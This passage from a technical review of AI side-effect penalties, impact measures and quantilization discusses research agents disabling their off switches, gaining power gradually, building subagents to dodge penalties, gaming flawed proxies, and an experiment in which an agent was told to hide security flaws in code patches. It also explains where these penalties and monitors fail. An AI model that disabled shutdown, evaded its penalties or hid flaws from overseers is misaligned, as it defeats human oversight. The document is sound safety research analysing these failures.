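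| AUP, starting state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, decrease-only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows differ only in the baseline. The agent blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state and put the vase back when it was inaction. An agent with no penalty did neither, so the penalties caused both faults.

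Relative reachability does worse than full AUP in this table, but Turner and colleagues tested it with an inaction baseline and a decrease-only penalty. They expect it would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty.

The two studies got different results on whether an agent with the starting state baseline disables its off switch. In the 2018 paper, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline, probably because disabling it was irreversible. With Turner and colleagues' version, the agent disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. The baseline therefore doesn't reliably stop an agent from disabling its off switch, and the result depends on the rest of the penalty.

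### What such small worlds can show

*Attainable Utility Preservation*, a later account of these experiments, reports that the off-switch board has only about 19 states. On a board this small, researchers can work out the best policy and confirm that the penalty itself rewards the bad behaviour, which rules out poor training as the cause. One case confirmed this way is enough to prove that a baseline can create a bad incentive.

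Success on these boards proves much less, because the researchers already knew which faults they were looking for and each board contains one of them. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these faults a bare minimum and don't claim to have found them all. They also gave their agents a perfect simulator for computing what would have happened under inaction. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so 19 states require 361 comparisons and a billion states require 10¹⁸.

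In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved testing to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It should leave green patterns alone, though its reward doesn't depend on them. AUP needed only one auxiliary reward function, which the researchers derived from a small network that compresses images of the board.

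In the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, a simple penalty for every cell that differs from the starting state limited side effects well, and in two of them better than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty, with 39% of the side effects.

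This fits the earlier argument that a frozen reference suits a static world and fails in a changing one. But the comparison is confounded, because the two penalties also measured deviation differently, one by counting cells and the other by changes in ability. The study included no agent with an inaction baseline, so it cannot show whether offsetting occurs in larger worlds. Turner and colleagues used such a baseline only to score the results, comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there if the game had run undisturbed.

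Other problems may arise at scale. In a note added in 2021, *Attainable Utility Preservation* predicts problems with effects far from the agent, such as those on the other side of the world, because they may hardly change what the agent itself can do.

### When people arranged the world

All these penalties are based on the idea that the world is already more or less how people want it. Turner and colleagues interpret the three baselines as different assumptions about how it got that way.

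The starting-state baseline assumes that people had arranged everything before the agent arrived, as in a house that its owners have tidied and left for the day. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way at the start will produce the right arrangement, as when a baker leaves dough to rise. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. For example, if a robot moves a table and the family then sets its chairs around it, the table's new position is now part of how they want the room.

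The vase on the belt violates the second assumption. People sent the robot because a process already under way is about to destroy something they value. More generally, a designer who gives an agent a task implies that the default course of events is wrong in at least one respect. The inaction baseline still contains that fault after the agent has corrected it.

Researchers disagree about how good the baseline needs to be. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should represent a safe policy, and that inaction can be disastrous when an agent is driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) require only that it represent what happens by default, since the agent does not cause those outcomes, even if they are bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes these baselines as reference points for measuring impact, not as standards of performance.

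Driving is a difficult case for either view. On a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The 2018 paper points out that a stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The paper suggests a better default, such as following the road, but says one is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

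### A frozen state and a counterfactual history

An impact measure can therefore use two kinds of fixed reference. The starting state stays the same however long the agent runs. The inaction baseline is a counterfactual history with a fixed starting point and a fixed rule, which is to do nothing, but the state it describes changes as the world would have changed without the agent. Comparing the world with an unchanging state leads to interference, while offsetting occurs because the inaction baseline keeps comparing it with a history that the agent has already, and rightly, departed from.

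Policy training has no close analogue of the second form. A network's weights change only through training, so the model that would exist without training is just the starting model. The nearest equivalent would be a control copy. If developers were teaching a model recent news while also training it on a doubtful reward, they could teach a second copy only the news and penalize the first for diverging from it. The penalty would then apply only to the effects of the reward. A KL penalty against the original model applies to the effects of both, much as the starting state baseline penalizes the agent for the customer's meal.

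Offsetting has no close counterpart in language model training either. It benefits the agent because the agent receives its reward for the vase once but is then penalized at every step. A language model in training is rewarded separately for each response, so it would lose that reward if it returned to its old behaviour.

A counterfactual history is also much harder to compute. Developers can store a copy of the starting model and compute its exact probabilities, but an agent can only estimate what would have happened without it, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the episode goes on. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment almost any action, even walking across a room, eventually leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one may fail to prevent real harm. They suggest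 comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, so that differences due to chance average out, but they knew of no impact measure that did this.

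## What the stepwise baseline leaves unpenalized

With a suitable deviation measure, the stepwise inaction baseline passed every test in both gridworld studies. But each new baseline includes the effects of the agent's previous actions, so if the penalty misses a change at the step when it happens, the agent is never penalized for it.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tower, and the penalty directly compares the state after each step with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on that step. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air in the first state and in the agent's grip in the second, but it is whole in both. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step, so the penalty never compares a broken vase with a whole one.

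A measure based on what the agent could still do would detect the drop immediately if the agent could not catch the vase. But it would miss harm that the agent could still prevent but won't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent has lost no options yet, because it could still take the vase off. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized then either.

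Turner and colleagues calculate how large the error can be for an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. One auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Its value is 1/(1 − γ) if the agent disables the switch immediately and γ/(1 − γ) if the agent waits, because it could still disable the switch on the second step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments.

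The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from some point on. The penalty then compares a rollout in which the agent acts once and then does nothing for k steps with one in which it does nothing for all k + 1 steps. The dropped vase ends up broken in the first and whole in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go.

Designers have to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single moment, the ninth step of the episode, so an effect that appears and matters only later costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, with less weight on later ones:

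rollout value = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γᵏ · V(state after k further steps of inaction)

If V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, a break n steps after the drop adds γⁿ to the deviation, so harm that is delayed long enough still goes almost unpenalized. At γ = 0.99, γⁿ is 0.98 for a delay of 2 steps, 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.007 for 500.

### The open door and the red light

A rollout predicts what would happen if the agent stopped acting, which may be quite different from what its plan would bring about. Krakovna has described two cases in which this difference leads to bad behaviour.

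In the first example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. A version discussed with Turner on the podcast AXRP (2021) adds a wind that will blow through the open door and break a vase. The table shows the deviation if a broken vase counts as 1 and nothing else counts.

| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
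| Leaves the door open | 1 | 1 at every step after the vase breaks |
| Closes the door behind it | 2 | 0 |

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase and the agent receives a penalty of 1. The default outcome now includes the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but an absolute penalty counts that as a second deviation. With a decrease-only penalty, closing the door would incur no penalty, but the agent would have no reason to use a step on it.

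In the second case, an agent drives along a straight road towards its goal, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. After that, running the light is the default and incurs no penalty, while braking would probably incur one. An inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car stayed parked and the pedestrian was unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

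Rollouts can also penalize the agent repeatedly for driving well. On a winding road, every turn of the wheel averts a crash and so counts as a large deviation. In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna calls this a general fault of rollouts that still needs fixing.

Turner had no clean solution to the door case. AXRP's host suggested that the agent could treat people's reactions to its actions differently from mechanical processes such as the wind, or that it could undo the effects of its means but keep the effects of its ends. Turner thought either might work in practice, but expected both to become messy and leave edge cases that an agent could exploit.

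### When undoing is the right thing to do

Braking at the light and closing the door are both forms of offsetting, because each undoes the effect of an earlier action. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for these useful corrections as well as the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Offsetting is harmful when the effect is part of the task, as with the rescued vase, and helpful when the effect is a by-product, as with the open door.

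Her preferred remedy is to return to the inaction baseline and prevent harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays whole. Designers then specify what the agent should achieve, which they have to do anyway, rather than everything it should avoid. Such rewards still have the drawbacks that Lindner and colleagues found.

Where designers can't change the reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. Rescuing the vase brings a reward, so the new baseline starts with the vase intact, and breaking it would count as a deviation. Opening the door brings no reward, so the baseline still has a closed door until the agent reaches the store. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion of the task. If the agent received a small reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step, which is the stepwise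 baseline again. The method also needs rollouts at each restart, since otherwise effects still under way would become part of the new baseline without being penalized.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps, and the penalty compares its result with that of τ steps of inaction. The agent then has a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse something it did last year. The penalty again misses effects that arrive after the τ steps.

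Krakovna also suggests calculating one penalty at the start by comparing the predicted effects of the agent's whole policy with those of inaction. The penalty would then depend on what the driver plans to do at the light instead of what would happen if it froze at the wheel. This requires a model that can predict the results of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

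### Paying once for a lasting change

The stepwise penalties in an episode add up to a penalty on path length. A trust region limits the size of each step but doesn't penalize the total, and an inaction baseline penalizes the current displacement from the baseline at every step.

Suppose a change has a deviation of d and lasts T steps, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty is λdT with an inaction baseline but λd with a stepwise baseline. If λ = 20, d = 0.005 and T = 1,000, the total penalty is 100 with the inaction baseline and 0.1 with the stepwise baseline.

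Suppose the change also gives the agent an extra 0.05 of reward per step, as a new machine in a factory might. With the inaction baseline, the change brings a penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 0.05 at every step, so the agent leaves things as they are. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only once, so the extra reward makes up for the penalty in two steps and is a net gain from then on. The same reasoning applies to each later change. A hundred such changes in the same direction would bring a total penalty of 10 and leave a displacement of 0.5, and the penalty for the next change would be no higher.

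Designers could respond by raising λ. If future reward is discounted at γ = 0.99, a permanent gain of g per step is worth 100g, so λ must be a hundred times as large as with the inaction baseline to deter the same changes. But the penalty for a change that lasts only one step would then also be a hundred times as large, and the agent might be unable to do its job.

Turner's original proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), did include a cumulative limit. A plan's score is its utility, which lies between 0 and 1, minus the total penalty for all its actions. Penalties are measured in units of the impact of a small reference action, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip, and the designer chooses how many of these units add up to 1. A plan that exceeds this budget scores worse than doing nothing.

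The budget also has to cover what the agent has already done. In one of Turner's examples, pressing a button has an expected benefit of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. An agent that counts only future penalties would never plan more than five presses, but if it kept being unlucky, it would replan after each press and continue indefinitely. Turner therefore counts past penalties against any plan that involves further action, but not against doing nothing, so the agent stops after about five presses. The count returns to zero at the end of each epoch, which could last 100 years.

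Splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't get around this budget. At each step, the penalty compares taking the next step of the plan and then waiting with waiting immediately. By the triangle inequality, these penalties add up to at least the difference between completing the plan and doing nothing from the start. Capping their sum therefore also caps displacement, whereas capping the sum of KL divergences would not.

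The version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 does not track or limit the total penalty. It subtracts each step's penalty from that step's reward, so an agent that steadily receives enough reward to offset the penalties can keep incurring them.

### Gradual gains in power

Researchers worry most about changes that make the agent more powerful, meaning better able to achieve a wide range of goals. AUP penalizes such gains directly, but two features of the 2019 formula keep the penalty small when the agent gains power slowly.

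The formula scales each penalty by dividing it by the total value of the auxiliary goals, which grows as the agent becomes more capable. This makes the total penalty smaller when the agent gains power gradually. For example, if an agent increases all its auxiliary values a thousandfold in a single jump, the penalty is 999λ. If it does so in steps of 1%, it takes 694 steps with a penalty of 0.01λ each, or about 6.9λ in total. The 2018 version avoids this reduction by dividing by the smallest reference impact calculated so far, which can't grow.

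The stepwise baseline can also under-penalize a long plan to gain power, because attainable utility already includes power the agent could gain later. If an agent knows how to take control of a factory in 100 steps, the value of its auxiliary goals is high before it starts. Taking the next step instead of waiting only avoids one step of delay. At γ = 0.996, a one-step delay reduces a future value by 0.4%, so the total penalty for the plan is about 0.4λ. A rollout doesn't necessarily help, because the agent could resume the plan after waiting.

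In 2020 Turner proposed a formula that addresses the scaling problem. It measures the agent's ability to pursue its own main goal, penalizes only increases in that ability, and divides the penalty by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. On the off-switch board, the agent then disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while under the original formula without rollouts it did so for λ up to 1. Turner left open whether the new formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments.

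The published gridworld results provide little evidence about gradual gains in power, because Turner and colleagues' episodes last at most 20 steps, in worlds where an agent can accumulate almost no power. By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner doubted that a penalty on a utility maximizer could cleanly prevent it from seeking power. He also expected competition to weaken any such penalty in practice, since each developer would be tempted to allow a little more impact than the last.

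### Time inconsistency

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection, about time-inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would pay to restrict its own later choices, and others could exploit this by charging it for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty has one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and never comes closer than 7 squares. Passing near the red button makes it easier to reach, which counts as impact. At γ = 0.9, for example, the red button is worth 0.48 from 7 squares away and 0.73 from 3.

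Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. It incurs one penalty for doing so, but can then take the direct route without further penalties, because passing the red button no longer changes how soon it could get there. This can bring a higher total than either route without the block, even though the block only rules out a move the robot would not have made anyway.

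Armstrong first presented this as a fault of the stepwise baseline, but the same example works with the starting state and inaction baselines. In a later analysis, he traced the cause to the deviation measure rather than to resetting the baseline at every step. Attainable utility depends on the best policy available to the agent, so the agent can change its penalty by changing which policies are available. If a measure depends only on the current and previous states, the penalty is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximizes that function has no reason to restrict itself.

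Armstrong added that this distinction is partly a matter of description. A designer could treat "unable to move south" as a property of the state instead of a restriction on the agent's actions. The agent would then count as time-consistent but would behave the same way.

Discussing the argument, another researcher agreed that other baselines can produce the same behaviour and pointed out that it is sometimes welcome, since an agent might give up general power and keep only the narrow abilities its task requires. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves dynamic consistency, but only in the sense that the agent expects to evaluate a plan the same way later as it does now. This does not stop the agent from gaining by restricting its options.

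### The subagent objection

An agent might also build another system, a subagent, to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this defeats the stepwise baseline in principle. In a deterministic world, if the agent does nothing while the subagent works, the actual and baseline states are identical and the penalty is zero. An inaction baseline combined with a measure of change in the world at large would still count the subagent's effects. Krakovna replied that this is another delayed effect. A rollout at the moment of creation includes the subagent's later actions, and designers can choose auxiliary goals that those actions would affect. Armstrong answered that creating a subagent might still incur a smaller penalty than any other useful plan. Turner's 2020 formula was meant partly to remove the motive for building a subagent, but Turner acknowledged that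 the improvements so far had not solved the problem and that it might be harder than the others.

### Adjusting the penalty as losses occur

Both the 2018 budget and the 2019 penalty require designers to decide in advance how strongly to restrain the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the restraint while the agent is running. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores each action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe baseline action in the same state. The main agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times this penalty.

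After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + c · (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and c sets how fast λ changes. A loss of 1 raises λ by c(1 − α), and a step with no loss lowers it by cα.

The resulting guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After n steps, the total loss equals αn plus the overall change in λ divided by c. There is also some value λ_safe above which the agent always takes the baseline action, whose loss is assumed to be zero. Once λ passes λ_safe it can only fall, so it never exceeds λ_safe + c. Therefore

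total loss ≤ αn + (λ_safe − λ_start)/c + 1

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary.

Here λ serves as the running account that the 2019 version of AUP lacks. But the allowance grows by α at every step, so the method limits the average rate of loss, not the total. At α = 0.05, it permits at least 500 losses of size 1 over 10,000 steps. Setting α to zero would cap the total loss. With λ_start = 0, λ_safe = 3 and c = 0.3, for example, the total could never exceed 11. But λ could then never fall, so every mistake would make the agent permanently more cautious.

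Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They called a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times to score each patch, and each time also gave it four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline and never contained a planted flaw.

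| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target, but the safer settings lost most of the benefit of the thorough patches. Each issue was a separate task, so the experiment could not show whether small changes build up in a shared environment.

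A second experiment used text adventures, in which earlier choices do affect later ones. In one game, over 100 steps, agents with targets of 5%, 10% and 15% had violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. At the 15% target, the average reward was about the same as without a penalty (55.5 versus 54.0). The overshoot at 5% is consistent with the formula, since its fixed terms matter more in a short run.

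Even with α at zero, the cap covers only what the designer counts as a loss. In the factory example, each new machine might look harmless on its own, so the recorded loss would be zero however much the factory had changed. A designer could instead record a loss whenever the factory's total change from its original state exceeded a threshold. But if the baseline action were to do nothing, the factory would stay past the threshold, the losses would continue, and the guarantee would fail. The baseline action would have to move the factory back towards its original state, which the agent could do by removing machines but not if the changes were irreversible.

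The method also learns only from losses that have already happened. Overman and Bayati consider it less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and see it as a complement to systems that monitor individual actions for such risks.

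## Quantilizers and the choice of base distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer limits how much more often an agent takes any given action than a trusted source of actions would, so its guarantee also covers harms that nobody thought to measure. Unlike Overman and Bayati's method, it needs no record of past losses.

### How a quantilizer chooses

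A designer supplies a base distribution D, a utility function U and a fraction q. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. Rank all the actions by U.
2. Starting from the best, collect actions until their combined probability under D reaches q. If the last action would overshoot, count only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

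With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that picks the best action D could produce.

MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that people with the same job would choose among four plans:

| Plan | Utility (profit) | People (D) | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
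|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 3 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick promising stocks | 5 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploit a pricing error | 8 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The top tenth of D consists of the last two plans, and the quantilizer chooses between them in the same 9-to-1 proportion as people do.

### The cost bound and its optimality

Step 3 divides each collected probability by q, and every other action gets zero. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as damage that U leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

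Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the trading example, if a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost rises from 0.01 to 0.1. This is exactly the limit, because the only plan with a nonzero cost also has the highest utility.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under this constraint. Suppose the bound must hold for every possible cost function. If a cost function is zero everywhere except at a single action, the bound holds only if the rule takes that action at most 1/q times as often as D does. Every acceptable rule must therefore obey this cap for every action. The quantilizer gets the most utility under the cap because it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

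The argument assumes that the cost function is unknown. A designer who knew that only crashes were costly could forbid them and maximize over the other plans. The designer does, however, need to know the average cost under D. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this average to set q. If the average error under the trusted distribution is 0.001 and the acceptable risk is 0.01, q should be 0.1. They caution that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

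### A cap on ratios compared with a KL penalty

If a policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, its KL divergence from the base is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. The reverse does not hold. A policy within 2.3 nats of the base could take an action that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base 13% of the time, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer could take it at most once in 100 million times.

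The optimal policy under a KL penalty also caps every ratio, at exp(R/β), but that cap depends on the range R of the reward. In the trading example, a penalty with β = 40 also limits the probability of a crash to 10%. If the profit from a crash doubles to 200, the penalized agent causes one 58% of the time. The quantilizer still causes one only 10% of the time, because it uses only the ranking of actions by reward. Heavy-tailed reward errors, which can make a KL penalty ineffective, therefore don't affect the quantilizer's cap.

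### When imitating or maximizing is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when this bound is worth having. Carey splits an action's true value into the stated utility U and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designers left out. The assumption is that human demonstrators lose at most k on average through the implicit part. If that part is never positive, so that U can overrate an action but never underrate it, then

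true value ≥ average U under the quantilizer − k/q

Suppose that utilities under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that k = 0.02. Imitating the base distribution guarantees an average of 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. A 0.2-quantilizer averages 0.9 in utility and loses at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so it guarantees 0.8. A 0.01-quantilizer averages about 1 but can lose up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, so its guarantee drops to about −1.

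The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of what people do brings a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so k is zero and the base looks harmless. But if the harmful half has slightly higher utility, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only from that half. Taylor also recognized this weakness. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization.

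Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on how far and how long it hopped. The quantilizers learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat maximizers trained by reinforcement learning on all three tasks, because the maximizers gamed every proxy. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of those two, a pinball game. Carey had only 380 recorded pinball games to learn from, and a network that imitates the best few of them only approximates a quantilizer.

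### Quantilizing a quantilizer

All of this assumes a fixed base distribution D. Suppose developers instead train a new base on the quantilizer's output and quantilize again with the same utility function. The first round keeps the top fraction q of D and multiplies the probabilities in that fraction by 1/q. The second keeps the top fraction q of what is left, which is the top q² of D, and multiplies by 1/q again. The result is a q²-quantilizer of D, and k rounds give a qᵏ-quantilizer.

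Suppose that a catastrophe costs 1, that the original base has an expected cost of 0.0001, and that q = 0.1.

| Rounds | Equivalent fraction of the original base | Bound on expected cost | Largest KL from the original base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1 | 9.2 |

After four rounds the bound guarantees nothing, since the expected cost could not exceed 1 anyway. In the worst case, where one action in 10,000 under D is catastrophic and those actions have the highest utility, the fourth quantilizer takes only catastrophic actions. Testing each version might not reveal the trend early on, because after the first round one action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and someone who checks 500 actions has a 61% chance of finding none.

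Using a larger q in each round only delays the point at which the bound passes 1. At q = 0.9, each round raises the bound by about 11%, so this takes 88 rounds. As with repeated KL updates, a designer can limit the total increase by fixing the number of rounds in advance. For example, ten rounds at q = 0.79 raise the bound by about as much as one round at q = 0.1.

Changing the utility function between rounds does not improve the guarantee, because the caps multiply no matter how each round ranks the actions. It may still help in practice, as refitting a reward model does, because a harmful action reaches the combined cap only if it ranks near the top in every round.

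### Many decisions in one episode

The same multiplication can happen within a single task. Suppose a trading agent places four orders, and four large sell orders in a row crash the market. People would place a large sell order each time with probability 0.1, independently of the other orders, so they would cause a crash once in 10,000 episodes. If a large sell order always has the highest utility, an agent that quantilizes each order separately at q = 0.1 places one every time and always causes the crash. An agent that ranks whole sequences of four orders and picks from the top tenth causes a crash in at most one episode in 1,000.

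Quantilizing T decisions separately can multiply the expected harm by as much as (1/q)ᵀ, while quantilizing the whole plan multiplies it by at most 1/q. The difference matters when harm comes from a combination of actions. If each decision does separate damage and does not affect the others, the expected harm from each grows by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the total.

Ranking whole plans performs much worse than quantilizing each decision separately. Suppose each decision's utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base, so that people average 0.5. Quantilizing each decision separately at q = 0.1 raises the average to 0.95. Quantilizing whole plans at the same q averages 0.75 per decision for plans of four decisions, but only 0.55 for plans of a hundred, because even the best tenth of long plans contain many mediocre steps. A designer can recover the other 0.4 only by giving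 up most of the guarantee.

### Best-of-n as a near relative

A program can imitate a quantilizer by drawing many actions from the base distribution and picking one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top tenth. This takes at least about 1/q draws per decision. Training a model to quantilize directly would avoid the repeated draws, but this is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on a newsletter from the research organization Forethought.

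The version of quantilization in common use is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This is because the chosen response is one of the n drawn, so its harm is at most the sum of theirs, which averages n times the harm of a single draw.

A 0.1-quantilizer always picks a response from the top tenth of the base distribution, while best-of-10 fails to do so 35% of the time, when all ten draws fall below the top tenth. On average, the quantilizer's choice ranks above 95% of the base's responses, and best-of-10's choice ranks above 91%. The quantilizer therefore does better on average under the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies.

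Best-of-10 also stays closer to the base. Researchers usually calculate its divergence as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. For long responses the error is negligible. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0002 nats at n = 10.

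Like other ways of optimizing a proxy, best-of-n can reduce true reward when pushed too far. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. With more samples, the response with the highest proxy score is increasingly likely to be one that the proxy overrates. They argue that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, and they offer an algorithm to find it. Their claim about the turning point holds if true quality changes direction only once as the proxy score rises. If true quality rises and falls repeatedly, the average true reward can have several peaks. The algorithm also needs examples scored by the true reward.

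*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) likewise stresses that best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the failures to reward models that are accurate only on responses typical of the base. Its remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that looks atypical. The base distribution then both supplies the candidates and helps rank them.

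### Best-of-n with a moving base

Drawing n responses for every answer takes a lot of compute. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected. The paper also shows that if the reward is the logarithm of the share of the base's responses that a given response beats, then, leaving ties aside, best-of-n is the optimum under a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore lets the policy move further from the base.

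A large n makes this training compute-intensive and unstable, so the method uses a small n and makes each round's trained model the base for the next. The best of two responses, each already the best of two, is the best of four, so M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to best-of-nᴹ from the original model. With n = 2, ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Each of these rounds doubles the upper bound on expected cost and, after the first few, adds about 0.69 nats of divergence from the original model. If the expected cost starts at 0.0001, the bound no longer guarantees anything after 14 rounds.

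In a summarization experiment, models trained towards the best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 distribution of a fixed base model stopped improving, sooner for smaller n. With a moving base, reward kept rising and the models kept moving further from the original. At equal distances from the original, both kinds of model scored about the same, so moving the base mainly changed how far training went.

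For larger models, Sessa and colleagues replace the stepwise base with a running average of the policy's weights. On Gemma 7B, this earned the same reward as copying the policy every 50 steps, with clearly lower divergence from the original model. The divergence still grew linearly throughout training, as the theory predicts for a base that moves at a steady rate. They present not having to commit to a level of regularization as an advantage, but developers then have to decide when to stop training. If 50 steps were enough to complete a round, a run of 1,000 steps would complete 20 rounds and amount to best-of-1,048,576. Real rounds are less complete, and a distilled network only approximates the target, so the exact cap does not carry over to it. Google used the method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

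### Finding a base to trust

A fixed base avoids this compounding, but designers have to find one. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from, and nobody can write one by hand. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an alignment forum, suggests training a language model on what people write and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model may still describe someone who only believes they are good. A model that imitates people also gives some probability to things no person would do, as Cohen and colleagues argue, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by 1/q.

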